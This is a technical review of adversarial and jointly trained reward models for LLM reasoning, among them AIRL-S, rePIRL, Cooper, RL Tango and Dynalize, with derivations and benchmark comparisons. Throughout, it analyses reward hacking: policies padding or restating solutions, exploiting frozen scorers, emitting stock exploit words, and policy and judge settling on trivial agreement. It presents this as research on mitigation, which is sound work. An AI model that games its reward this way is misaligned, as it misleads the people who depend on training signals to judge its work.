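Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer a reward that would explain examples of good behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a given reward to find good behaviour. The inverse approach helps when people can demonstrate a task, such as driving, more easily than they can write down a reward for it.

Behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any driver's choices, because it makes every route equally good. Researchers therefore often assume that demonstrators choose each course of action with a probability proportional to exp(total reward). If three routes have total rewards of 2, 1 and 0, drivers take them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. The learner searches for the reward that makes the observed choices most probable, which rules out zero for everything if drivers clearly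 prefer some routes.

To turn exp(total reward) into a probability, the learner has to divide it by the sum of exp(total reward) over every possible course of action. The learner can easily compute this sum for three routes, but cannot compute it over every text a language model could write.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the sum by training a classifier. Their method is known as AIRL. The classifier, or discriminator, sees actions from the demonstrations and actions from the current policy, and estimates the probability that each one came from a demonstration:

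D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π).

Here π is the policy's probability of taking the action and f is a score that the discriminator learns. The reward for the action is log(D/(1 − D)), which simplifies to f − log π.

Suppose demonstrators take an action 60% of the time in some situation and the policy takes it 20% of the time. If the discriminator is trained on equal numbers of examples from each, its best estimate of the probability that the action came from a demonstrator is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, and the reward is log 3 = 1.10. For an action that demonstrators take 10% of the time and the policy 40%, the best estimate is 0.2 and the reward is −1.39. The policy learns to take the first action more often and the second less often. The trainer then updates the discriminator on the policy's new behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

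Once the policy matches the demonstrators, the discriminator can do no better than chance, so D is 0.5 for every action and the reward is zero. The score f is still informative because it equals the logarithm of the demonstrators' probability for each action. Fu and colleagues therefore take the reusable reward from f.

### From demonstrations to right answers

AIRL-S treats each reasoning step as an action and the prefix before it as the situation. The demonstrations are solutions with right answers, which the policy itself usually supplies. The policy and the scorer start from the same language model, except that the scorer's last layer returns a single number. Each round of training goes as follows:

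1. The program draws a batch of questions from a store of right solutions.
2. The policy writes several new solutions to each question (eight in the experiments).
3. The trainer updates the discriminator, raising D on the steps of stored solutions and lowering it on the steps of new ones.
4. The trainer updates the policy.
5. The program adds the new solutions with right answers to the store.

The policy's objective combines the step rewards with ordinary answer checks:

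λ × (objective from step rewards) + (1 − λ) × (GRPO objective from answer checks).

Jin and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so their main experiments never use the learned reward alone. The method needs only the answer checks that GRPO already uses, and no step labels.

The first step draws questions from the store, so a question enters training only if it has a known correct solution. If the initial policy fails to solve a question and the developer has no solution from elsewhere, the question is left out. These are the questions from which GRPO learns nothing and for which VeriGate uses its PRM.

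Jin and colleagues use the trained scorer in best-of-N, beam search, and Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly extends partial solutions that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. In all three, a solution's score is its lowest step score. The program adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

This is a weighted vote. On MATH-500, choosing the single highest-scoring solution without voting worked worst of the methods tested. The sum works as a vote only if the scores are positive. Ten solutions that share an answer and score −0.1 each would total −1.0 and lose to one solution at −0.5, so log(D/(1 − D)) needs shifting or rescaling first, which the paper's formula omits.

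### What a perfect discriminator would learn

If the store held only correct solutions newly sampled from the current policy, and the discriminator were perfect, we could use Bayes' rule to work out what the discriminator's rewards mean.

Let π(prefix) be the probability that the policy writes a given prefix, and V(prefix) its chance of reaching the right answer from there. Among right solutions, the prefix appears with probability π(prefix) × V(prefix) / V(question). Among all the policy's solutions, it appears with probability π(prefix). The discriminator reads the whole prefix, so its best value for D/(1 − D) is the first probability divided by the second, and

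step reward = log [V(prefix) / V(question)].

If the policy solves a question half the time, a first step that raises its chance to 0.8 gets a reward of log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, and one that lowers it to 0.2 gets log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. A perfect discriminator therefore models the probability of success without being trained to predict it. It needs no extra continuations from each prefix, but in practice it has to generalise from similar prefixes, as IPVRM does.

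For the first step, this reward is log(V after the step / V before it). Later steps are still compared with the question, not with the previous step.

| Point in the solution | V | Step reward | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.5 | | |
| After step 1 | 0.8 | +0.47 | +0.47 |
| After step 2 | 0.6 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| After step 3 | 1.0 | +0.69 | +0.51 |

Step 2 makes success less likely but still earns a positive reward. The last column, which equals log(V after / V before) at every step, would describe each step's contribution better. Its entries add up to 0.69 no matter how many steps the solution has.

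The rewards themselves do not cancel in this way. If the trainer credits each step with the sum of the rewards that follow, a policy that has reached V = 0.8 can restate the problem and collect another 0.47. The same incentive led Setlur and colleagues' policies to rephrase the question. Jin and colleagues report that solutions grew longer during training with AIRL-S, which they interpret as the policy using more computation. Accuracy also rose, so the extra text can't all have been padding, but a reward of this form would encourage some padding.

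Learning the reward accurately is also hard because f has to include the policy's log probability. A 30-token step whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has a log probability of −6.7. To produce a reward of 0.47, f must be about −6.2, so a 10% error in f would be larger than the reward. The correct value of f also changes whenever the policy's probabilities change.

### Old solutions and lucky ones

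The actual store also keeps right solutions from earlier in training. A perfect discriminator's reward is then

log [share of stored solutions that begin with the prefix / share of current solutions that do].

This can penalise a good method for being new. In the geometry problem, a policy can start with complex numbers or a coordinate grid. Training raised its success rate from 10% to 90% with complex numbers, from 50% to 60% with the grid, and from 40% to 70% overall. These rates imply that the policy chose complex numbers in a quarter of its attempts before training and a third afterwards. Only 6% of its correct solutions from before training started with complex numbers.

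| What the store holds | Reward for complex numbers | Reward for the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions from the current policy | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| Half from each policy | −0.31 | +0.12 |
| Right solutions from the old policy | −1.67 | +0.34 |

With half of the store out of date, both rewards already have the wrong sign. Updating the discriminator every round doesn't fix this, because the discriminator would be learning the old examples correctly. Jin and colleagues suggest periodically removing low-quality entries, but the old solutions in this example are good, so removing entries by age would help more. Old solutions do help keep up the reward for methods that still work but that the policy is starting to abandon.

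False positives also enter the store, because the answer checker alone determines which solutions count as right. The discriminator then learns to treat their unsound steps as typical of good solutions. Taking logarithms makes this problem worse. A Miracle Step that raises the chance of a right answer from 0.1 to 1 increases the reward by log 10 = 2.30, while a sound last step that raises it from 0.9 to 1 increases it by 0.11. The Miracle Step therefore gets about 22 times as much reward as the sound step, compared with nine times as much if the reward were the plain difference in success probability.

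### AIRL-S against PRIME and answer checks

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 160,000 questions, about 141,000 of them in mathematics and the rest in programming. The model's average score on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming rose from 48.9% to 57.5%. They also trained the same model with PRIME under the same settings and compared the two methods on three mathematics tests, with and without a best-of-64 search that uses each method's own scorer.

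| Method | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 16.7% | 55.4% | 78.4% | 50.2% |
| AIRL-S | 26.7% | 59.0% | 80.2% | 55.3% |
| PRIME, best-of-64 | 20.0% | 62.7% | 84.2% | 55.6% |
| AIRL-S, best-of-64 | 30.0% | 67.5% | 86.4% | 61.3% |

The ten-point lead on AIME 2024 is only three of its 30 problems but accounts for about two thirds of the 5.1-point average lead. On the other two tests, AIRL-S led by an average of 2.7 points. The search added 5.4 points for PRIME and 6.0 for AIRL-S, so nearly all of the final lead came from the policies, and the two scorers were about equally useful for choosing among their own policy's solutions.

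Jin and colleagues also trained with GRPO on answer checks alone (equivalent to λ = 0) to find out what the learned reward contributed. Mixing the two rewards (λ = 0.5) gave higher accuracy on both the training and the validation questions. Neither this gain nor PRIME's advantage over answer checks isolates the benefit of updating the scorer.

They also tested the scorer on solutions from other models. In best-of-64, averaged over four policies and the three mathematics tests, it did 2.4 points better than Math-Shepherd's PRM and 1.4 points better than EurusPRM-Stage2, an implicit PRM. Math-Shepherd's PRM uses an older base model (Mistral-7B), which may explain part of the 2.4 points, rather than the training method.

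### The claim about reward hacking

As with PRIME, there is a good argument that the updates should help. Suppose the discriminator overrates a stock phrase, and the policy starts to use it in 60% of its solutions. If only 20% of correct solutions contain the phrase, a discriminator trained on fresh examples learns to give it a reward of log(0.2/0.6) = −1.10. If the phrase is harmless and also appears in 60% of correct solutions, its reward falls to zero, and the policy gains nothing by using it more.

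This protection doesn't cover tricks that fool the answer checker, and the discriminator has to notice the phrase before the policy has changed much.

The form of the reward, rather than the updates, may provide some protection. Since the reward is f − log π, making a step ten times as probable lowers its reward by 2.3 even if f never changes. This discourages a policy from settling on one sentence, as the policy trained on minimum scores did in *Reward Under Attack*. But the −log π term also gives a very improbable step a high reward unless f is equally low, and a frozen f may not be low on text unlike its training data.

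Jin and colleagues do not measure reward hacking. They do not check whether the learned reward and accuracy diverge during training, score the policy's solutions with an independent scorer, or train a second policy against a frozen copy of their own scorer. The comparison with PRIME can't isolate the effect of updating the scorer, because PRIME updates its scorer too. Cui and colleagues' comparison of a frozen and an updated EurusPRM is still the better evidence on updating.

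The paper extends the claim to search, where the argument for updating the scorer does not apply. Developers freeze the scorer once training ends, so in best-of-64 it is an ordinary static PRM. Its training data included recent solutions from the policy trained alongside it, which should reduce distribution shift for that policy but not for the other policies.

### Will the reward work for another policy?

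Jin and colleagues criticise PRIME's reward for depending on the policy, which they say makes it unsuitable for training new policies or guiding other models. They describe their own reward as "actor-independent" and theoretically invariant to the environment's dynamics. They base both claims on a result from Fu and colleagues that is much narrower.

The dynamics are the rules for what happens after an action. In one of Fu and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to reach a goal in a small maze by going round a wall on the left. The researchers learned a reward from successful runs, then changed the maze so that the only route was on the right. A reward based on the agent's position alone still led it to the goal, but one based on both its position and its move encouraged the old route, which was now blocked.

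They then disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A new policy trained on the position-only reward learned to crawl and scored 130, while one trained on the true reward scored 316. Policies trained on rewards learned with an earlier adversarial method scored below −40.

Their theorem guarantees that a learned reward leads to the best behaviour under any dynamics if three conditions hold:

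- the true reward depends only on the current state
- the learned reward depends only on the current state
- the dynamics link every state to every other.

Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either in one move, and links can form chains. Fu and colleagues also prove that no reward that depends on the action can be safe under all dynamics.

The first two conditions barely restrict the reward for text, because the state after a step already contains the step, so any score for a step can be rewritten as a score for the longer prefix. The third condition fails because a prefix can arise only from the same text without its last step. In Mia's problem, two alternative second steps lead to linked prefixes because both follow from the same first step, but no chain of links connects either prefix to the first step or to the bare question. The learned reward can therefore contain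 bonuses that differ between parts of the tree and cannot be detected from the demonstrations.

Even if all three conditions held, the theorem would protect only against changes in dynamics. The dynamics of written reasoning never change, because they consist of adding the next step to the text. A developer can switch to another policy or another set of questions without changing them, so invariance to dynamics guarantees nothing about either switch.

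The reward also depends directly on the policy, because the formula f − log π contains the training policy's probability for the step. In the ideal case, the reward is a ratio of that policy's success probabilities. AIRL-S uses all of log(D/(1 − D)) for search, whereas Fu and colleagues would keep only part of f. As the policy's solutions approach the stored ones, log(D/(1 − D)) approaches zero everywhere and stops distinguishing good steps from bad ones.

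The scorer improved best-of-64 results for all four policies, which is better evidence that it can be reused than the theory is. But the implicit PRM in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* also worked on other models' solutions, so a reward that depends on one policy in theory can still be reused with others.

### Learning from a stronger model's solutions

In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply inverse reinforcement learning using examples from a stronger model. That model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote four solutions to each of 7,000 mathematics and 7,000 programming problems. The scorer gives every token a value and learns to score Claude's solutions and the policy's own correct ones above the policy's failed ones.

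Including the policy's own correct solutions among the good examples makes style a less reliable way for the scorer to tell good from bad. If every good example came from Claude and every bad one from a small Qwen model, the scorer could separate them by recognising Claude's style without judging the reasoning. Wu and colleagues added the policy's correct solutions because training was unstable without them. Leaving them out lowered the 3-billion-parameter policy's average from 33.5% to 31.7%, the same as with answer checks alone.

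The scorer's loss is

weighted average score of failed solutions − average score of good solutions.

Wu and colleagues use the average score per token, not the total, to make hacking harder. They weight each failed solution in proportion to exp(its total score) / (the policy's probability of writing it). In theory, these weights correct for drawing the failures from the policy instead of the distribution that the scorer implies.

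In practice the weights can be extremely uneven. For example, two failed solutions of 200 and 300 tokens, with an average log probability of −0.3 per token, have total log probabilities of −60 and −90. If their total scores are similar, the longer one gets about 10 trillion times the weight, and the scorer learns almost entirely from it. Even so, Wu and colleagues found that the weighted version beat an alternative that updated the policy more often between scorer updates.

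The policy's reward is the answer check plus the scorer's values multiplied by 0.05 or 0.1, so the answer check has much more influence than in AIRL-S. The next table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The single-attempt column is from a run that always chooses the most probable token, and the other columns average 16 randomly sampled attempts per problem.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B, single attempt | Qwen2.5-3B, 16 attempts | Qwen3-4B, single attempt | Qwen3-4B, 16 attempts |
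|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 24.2% | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| Answer checks | 31.7% | 30.1% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| PRIME | 29.9% | 29.1% | 39.3% | 37.5% |
| rePIRL | 33.5% | 30.8% | 41.6% | 38.5% |

With 16 attempts instead of one, rePIRL's lead over answer checks shrinks from 1.8 to 0.7 points for the smaller policy and from 3.2 to 1.2 for the larger one. This is again partly because of AIME. On a single attempt, the smaller policy solved three AIME problems after rePIRL and one after training with answer checks, and the two extra problems account for about three quarters of its 1.8-point lead. The leads in programming were larger, at 3.6 and 4.3 points, but Wu and colleagues measured them only with single attempts.

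The policies trained with answer checks or PRIME had no access to Claude's solutions, so the comparison reflects differences in data as well as algorithms. A fairer baseline first imitated Claude's solutions and then trained on answer checks. It reached only 25.7% and 34.7% in mathematics, because imitating Claude had made the policies worse than before training. Claude's solutions were more useful for learning a reward than for copying. Results were similar when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the examples.

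Training the smaller policy on mathematics took 13.3 hours with rePIRL, 14.6 with PRIME and 9 with answer checks alone. These times don't include generating Claude's solutions.

### Training on the learned reward alone

Wu and colleagues went further than Jin and colleagues in testing the scorer without the answer reward. In one experiment, they removed that reward from the policy's objective but kept updating the scorer, and they report a gain of 13.6% over the starting model on MATH-500. The checker's verdicts still determined which solutions the scorer treated as failures, so the experiment tests one of the two forms of protection that PRIME combines. An updated scorer can apparently improve a policy without a direct reward for right answers, at least over a short run.

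In another experiment, the researchers froze the finished scorer and used it to train a new policy from Qwen3-4B-Base on the MATH problems, again without an answer reward. The new policy did about as well as one trained on answer checks. This suggests that a frozen scorer need not ruin training, though the conditions were favourable because the new policy started from the same base model as the scorer and the original policy. The researchers also had to penalise wrongly formatted solutions to prevent reward hacking.

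These two experiments used different policies, so they don't show whether updating the scorer made a difference. Rerunning the second experiment with an updated scorer would have tested this, but neither paper includes that comparison.

The scorer also helped on MATH problems that Qwen3-4B-Base could not solve. Training on answer checks barely changed accuracy for a long time because there were almost no right answers to reward, while training with the scorer raised it early. A scorer trained on a stronger model's solutions can help with questions that would never enter AIRL-S's store if the policy had to supply every solution.

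### Is PRIME's reward too restrictive?

Wu and colleagues argue that PRIME depends on strong assumptions. According to one of their propositions, the ratio of two models' probabilities can score both steps and whole solutions only under two conditions:

- the outcome reward is the total reward for the solution
- each step's reward equals the change in the value of the prefix.

They object mainly to the first. If the outcome is only labelled right or wrong, PRIME spreads that one label over the steps and leaves out anything else that might make a step good, such as being concise.

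The objection matters to a developer who wants concise or readable solutions. For a developer who wants correct answers, the first condition just describes the goal, and the second is a reasonable definition of a step's contribution to it. The proof also establishes less than the proposition states. It shows where each assumption enters PRIME's derivation, but it doesn't rule out other assumptions that would work.

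Gao, Chen and colleagues raise a more serious objection, that PRIME's training leaves individual token scores undetermined. The objection also applies to rePIRL, whose loss compares the average scores of two solutions, so credit can move between tokens within a solution without changing either average. AIRL-S avoids this in principle because its discriminator scores every prefix separately. Neither paper tests whether its scorer can find the first wrong step, the ability ProcessBench measures, so it is unknown whether AIRL-S locates mistakes any better than rePIRL.

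## Reward models and verifiers trained alongside the policy

PRIME and AIRL-S each use a special kind of scorer that can learn from answer checks. Developers can also keep training an ordinary reward model, or a language model that writes out its judgements, alongside the policy. In the clearest test, a policy collapsed when it trained against a frozen reward model and improved when the same model kept learning, although that model scored whole solutions rather than steps. Joint training also introduces new failures, because the policy and its judge can learn behaviours that get both of them rewarded without improving either.

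### The same reward model frozen and updated

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model that reads the question, the known answer and the policy's solution, and returns one score for the whole solution. They wanted a more flexible judge than an answer checker such as Math-Verify, which often fails to recognise a right answer in an unexpected format. On a set of mathematics solutions, Math-Verify accepted 360, of which 345 were correct, but it missed 204 of the 549 correct solutions.

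Cooper relies on the checker only when it accepts a solution. The policy writes 16 solutions to each question, and GRPO trains it on the reward model's scores alone. The reward model then gets its own update:

1. The program picks one of the solutions that Math-Verify accepted.
2. An assistant model rewrites it so that it ends in a wrong answer.
3. Math-Verify checks that the new answer is wrong, and the assistant tries again if it isn't.
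4. The trainer minimises −log σ(score of the original − score of the rewrite), which pushes the two scores apart.

The new labels come from the answer checker and the assistant, which was a copy of the initial policy. Questions without an accepted solution contribute nothing to the update.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, five benchmarks | Llama-3.2-1B, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
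| None (before training) | 54.63% | 54.57% | 38.50% |
| Answer checks | 57.55% | 57.48% | 42.19% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.70% | 29.17% | 24.80% |
| Updated reward model | 58.05% | 58.02% | 42.69% |

These averages come from the individual scores. The paper reports an average of 38.91% for the frozen Qwen run, which would make the collapse look much milder than it was.

Around step 120 of that run, the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58% to below 52%. The final accuracy of 29.7% suggests that it kept falling. The frozen reward model had access to the right answer and judged 89% of test solutions correctly, but the policy still learned to get high rewards for wrong solutions. When the reward model was updated during training, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

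This comparison was missing from the work of Cui and colleagues, whose runs all included a direct reward for right answers. In Cooper, the policy's only reward came from the reward model, whether frozen or updated, so the difference between the two conditions must be due to the updates.

It is less clear how the updates helped. The policy's own wrong solutions never serve as negative examples, so the reward model does not learn directly from the solutions it wrongly scores highly. Its test-set accuracy also stayed near 89.7% throughout, so it did not get better at scoring solutions in general. Perhaps the updates worked because the two solutions in each pair differ mainly in whether they reach the right answer, which would stop the reward model from relying on wording.

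The updated reward model beat answer checks by only about half a point on both policies. For a developer who already has a checker, Cooper mostly prevents damage that a frozen reward model would have caused. Hong and colleagues leave extending Cooper to step rewards for future work.

### Training a PRM against deliberate errors

A process reward model can also learn from an opponent other than the policy. Juneja and colleagues use a generator that inserts errors into correct steps. The two models train in turns, with one receiving five updates while the other stays fixed.

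| Generator's step | PRM's verdict | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| Right | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Right | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

In the paper, a program called an oracle decides whether the generator's step is wrong. It compares the step with the original from a worked solution in the MATH dataset. The new step must be similar but not identical to the original, and between half and twice its length. The program then looks for changes in the algebra or the numbers, illegal operations such as dividing by zero, and inconsistent units. For example, changing 42 to 43 in "Together they cost 12 + 30 = 42 dollars" makes the step wrong.

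This method produces labels without human annotators, but it requires a worked solution to every question. It also trains the PRM only on small departures from those solutions, whereas a policy may go wrong by choosing an approach that cannot work.

The generator's errors became harder to spot. One question involved a die whose faces change after the first roll, with a one-third chance of one outcome and a two-thirds chance of the other. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it worked out both cases correctly but averaged them without weighting them by their probabilities, which gives 1/4 instead of the right answer, 2/9. The generator rarely made errors about when a theorem applies, and the PRM kept missing such errors.

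The paper includes a proof that training converges quickly to an equilibrium, where neither model can gain by changing only its own behaviour. The proof adds two terms to each model's objective, a penalty for moving away from its starting point and a bonus for varied output. It then assumes that the game is "strongly monotone", which roughly means that following both models' incentives always brings them closer to the equilibrium. Juneja and colleagues infer this from each objective having a single peak when the other model stays fixed. That inference can fail here because the two rewards do not add up to a constant, so the models' effects on each other can outweigh the added terms, which had weights of only 0.01.

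The proof also assumes that the models can assign any probabilities, whereas real training adjusts network weights. The paper therefore notes in a footnote that it does not claim to find the equilibrium. The bonus for varied output still helped in practice. Without it, one guided model's average on three benchmarks fell from 84.7% to 80.4%.

The main experiments use the finished PRM to guide other models' search. The next table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, recalculated from the individual scores. The competing PRM was trained on labels from tree search. In the last column, the solver evaluated its own attempts.

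| Solver | Rival PRM | Adversarially trained PRM | Solver as its own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.7% | 83.3% | 80.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3% | 83.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.9% | 81.8% | 80.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.0% | 52.9% | 45.3% |

The paper reports an average gain of 3.4 points over the rival, but the gain calculated from the scores is 2.3. It also reports a gain of 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance questions unlike the training data, but the scores there differ by only 3.1. The gain on OlympiadBench is 5.2 points. On MATH-500, which resembles the training data, the new PRM was 0.9 points worse, so its advantage is entirely on less familiar problems.

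The paper misprints the rival PRM's average for Gemma-3-27B as 72.6%. The five scores average 79.9%, which is higher than the result of a tree search without a trained PRM. The paper's conclusion that the rival PRM becomes harmful with a larger solver depends on the misprinted average.

Juneja and colleagues also trained a policy, Gemma-3-12B, with GRPO. It averaged 49.8% on the same benchmarks with answer checks alone, 52.5% with the rival PRM added and 56.9% with theirs. The PRM stayed frozen, and the reward summed its step scores. Gao, Xu and colleagues' policy had learned to pad its solutions under the same rule. Here the training adjusted only a small set of added parameters at a low learning rate, which may have kept the policy from changing enough to exploit the sum. The result shows that training a PRM against deliberate errors can make it a better frozen scorer, but not how long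 it would remain reliable if a policy were trained harder against it.

### Verifiers that learn from the policy's solutions

*RL Tango* (2025) uses a language model as a verifier, which assesses each step in writing and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the verifier, both with reinforcement learning. The verifier receives a reward if its final verdict matches the answer checker's, plus a bonus for following the required format. As in PRIME, the only new labels are answer checks.

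The verifier could therefore reach the right verdict from wrong assessments of the steps. On the two hardest sets of problems in ProcessBench, however, it found errors better than Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, although its base model was about a tenth the size. Writing an accurate assessment first presumably helps it reach the right verdict. Compared with outcome reward alone, Tango improved policies by an average of 25.5% on five competition benchmarks. This gain is relative, so solving a few more very hard problems can raise it considerably.

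The policy's reward combines the checker's verdict with +1/K for each step the verifier approves and −1/K for each step it rejects, where K is the number of steps. *RL Tango* presents dividing by K as removing any bias towards a particular number of steps. But Rahman and colleagues found that a policy they trained with this rule learned to put its whole solution into one step. Tango's direct reward for right answers should limit that incentive, except on questions where all the policy's answers are right or all are wrong.

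*RL Tango* also argues that its verifier is harder to hack than PRIME's scorer because it samples its judgements at random. This seems doubtful, because a policy learns from average rewards, and a phrase that makes the verifier approve a wrong step 90% of the time still raises that average. Randomness makes the exploit slower to discover but doesn't remove it. Continuing to train the verifier on answer checks seems to protect it better.

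Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, divide long solutions into slices of around 320 tokens or fewer. A second model, the discriminator, judges each slice sound or unsound, and the policy's reward is the answer check plus the share of sound slices. The discriminator first learns the format from examples that OpenAI's o4-mini labelled. It then learns from two sources while the policy trains:

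- It earns a reward for telling slices of reference solutions from slices that the policy wrote. Their origin is known, so these labels cost nothing.
- It earns half as much weight for judgements that agree with the answer checker about the whole solution.

These two tasks can conflict. If the policy writes a sound slice in its own style, the first reward encourages the discriminator to mark it down. The second encourages it to approve every slice of a solution with a correct answer, including a Miracle Step. The researchers warn that the discriminator may drift towards approving too much while the policy learns to write plausible but shallow steps. The policy could also pad its solutions, because harmless extra slices raise the share of sound ones, much as split steps did for Rahman and colleagues' policy.

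The policies still improved. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 54.0% to 61.3% on the 2024 AIME, and its Llama-based counterpart from 43.7% to 53.7%. Each score is an average over 30 runs, so it is much less noisy than most AIME results. Across all seven benchmarks, the gains were 3.8 and 4.8 points. All these gains are relative to the same policy before this training, so they do not separate the discriminator's contribution from that of the answer checks.

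Written proofs have no final answer for a program to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) alternates between improving a proof verifier and using it to train a proof generator. A second check, called meta-verification, reduces how often the verifier reports problems that don't exist. The generator also earns rewards for finding and fixing problems in its own proofs before submitting them. As the proofs get harder to judge, the researchers use more computation for verification and turn the results into new labels without human annotation. This method extends joint training to tasks that PRIME and Tango cannot handle. But repeating the verification does not remove an error that the verifier makes every time, a problem that also affects Rahman and colleagues' majority votes.

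### When judging becomes too easy

One model can also act as both policy and judge. In Liu, Zang and colleagues' *SPARK* (2025), the policy learns to judge and correct its own earlier solutions, using labels from the answer checker. Its reward for solving problems still comes from the checker, so it can't earn that reward by judging its own wrong answers correct. On seven benchmarks of mathematics and logic with images, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 58.8%, compared with 55.2% for ordinary GRPO.

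In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs. The model scores each program in a pair, and they rescale the scores to between 0 and 1. Tests show which programs are correct. They describe two ways this training can collapse.

In the first case, the model writes empty or obviously wrong programs. It can easily recognise them as wrong, so it earns high rewards for judging while its programs get worse. On problems where every attempt fails the tests, the reward for correct programs does not discourage this. The researchers therefore train the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program, so a batch of empty programs earns no reward for judging.

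In the second, the judge gives every program a score near 0.5. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the distance from the truth, and the judge can't yet tell correct programs from incorrect ones. A score of 0.5 always earns 0.5, while a confident guess earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, so both average 0.5 but only the guess is risky. Singh and colleagues therefore give no reward for a score more than 0.2 from the truth. A score of 0.5 then earns nothing, while a confident guess still averages 0.5. One drawback is that the judge can no longer earn a reward by expressing uncertainty.

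With these safeguards, the model scored 2.7 to 8.7 points higher on three programming benchmarks than one trained only to write programs, using the same number of rollouts. To test whether the judge needs fresh examples, the researchers trained another model to judge programs that the policy had written before training. This model did worse on all three benchmarks when each model chose among its own programs. The result supports updating a judge as the policy changes, but the judge's scores never served as the policy's reward, so the experiment provides little evidence about reward hacking.

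A verifier can also succeed by always giving the more common verdict. Early in Tango's training most solutions were wrong, and the verifier soon learned to reject everything. Tango corrects for this by weighting each right solution in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of right solutions, and each wrong one likewise by the number of wrong solutions. With 10 right solutions and 90 wrong ones, each right solution counts three times as much as a wrong one, so the wrong solutions have three times the total weight of the right ones instead of nine times. IPVRM's weights give the two groups equal totals.

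### Agreement on the same mistake

Without known answers, a policy and its judge have no external check. The policy's most common answer is usually treated as correct instead. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows why this works at first and then fails. Suppose the policy writes ten solutions to a question, all of them wrong, and two share the most common answer. Those two get an undeserved reward, but the other eight correctly get none. Training then makes the rewarded answer more common. Once nine solutions share it, only one of the ten gets the right reward.

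In the experiments, the share of solutions that received the right reward under majority voting fell from about 95% to 80%. To counter this, the same model also acts as a verifier. It checks the solutions that reach the most common answer, and the trainer discards the question if the verifier rejects at least half of them. To train the verifier, the trainer labels solutions with the most common answer as correct, and labels an equal number of judgements on a single solution with the rarest answer as incorrect. These labels come from the policy's own votes and are sometimes wrong.

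With this filter, more than 90% of rewards stayed correct, and the share of retained questions with a correct majority answer rose from 75% to 88%. The researchers also tested a version in which the model was not trained as a verifier. These are Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average first-attempt scores on four benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority voting alone | 33.1% |
| CoVerRL | 36.9% |
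| CoVerRL without training the verifier | 33.4% |
| CoVerRL without discarding questions | 34.6% |

Almost all of the gain disappeared when the verifier was left untrained, so the verifier needed continued training here. Even after training, it rejected only about half of the wrong solutions, along with roughly 5% of the right ones. The policy's confident errors that the verifier accepts stay in the training data and can spread.

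Equal numbers of positive and negative examples mattered here too. In a comparison system trained on unequal numbers, the verifier learned to reject every solution, and accuracy after self-correction fell from about 45% to almost zero.

*Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) starts with known answers for 1% to 10% of its science questions. The model writes solutions and also proposes ways to check them, such as working backwards from the result. A separate, fixed model carries out these checks. In the first stage, a proposed check earns a positive reward only if it passes every correct solution, and the reward rises with the share of wrong solutions it rejects. The second stage has no known answers, so a solution's reward is the share of checks it passes. Rewarding varied checks makes it harder for the model to get its own solutions passed by repeating one lenient check. It cannot reveal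 a false assumption built into all the checks, and the fixed model may have weaknesses of its own.

### Old exploits and new ones

Another possible remedy for hacking is to find the exploits and retrain the reward model to reject them. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested this in psychological counselling and creative writing. These tasks have no answer checker, so the reward came from models trained to predict which responses people prefer. As the policies trained, their reward kept rising while their scores on separate benchmarks peaked and then fell. About 60% of the counselling policy's replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost all of the writing policy's stories contained the word "galactic".

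For counselling, the researchers built about 15,000 pairs from the exploits they had found. Each pair contained a high-scoring reply without the exploits and a reply that used at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 pairs, trained a new reward model and trained a policy against it. Again the reward rose and the benchmark score fell, mostly because of new exploits. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test data (78.6% compared with 78.5%).

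This result does not contradict Cooper's, because the two experiments tested different things. Cooper updated its reward model at every step, while the retrained counselling reward model stayed frozen throughout the new run, so the policy had as much time as before to find the reward model's remaining weaknesses. The counselling reward model also had no reliable checker to correct it. The result is evidence against retraining once, but it doesn't show whether repeated retraining would have worked.

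The researchers' own method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model frozen but changes the total reward during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's latest responses and their scores, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and can propose one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every response for the behaviours on the list:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

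The new labels thus come from two language models. The table shows the benchmark scores, which use different scales for the two tasks.

| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, step 200 | Writing, best | Writing, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

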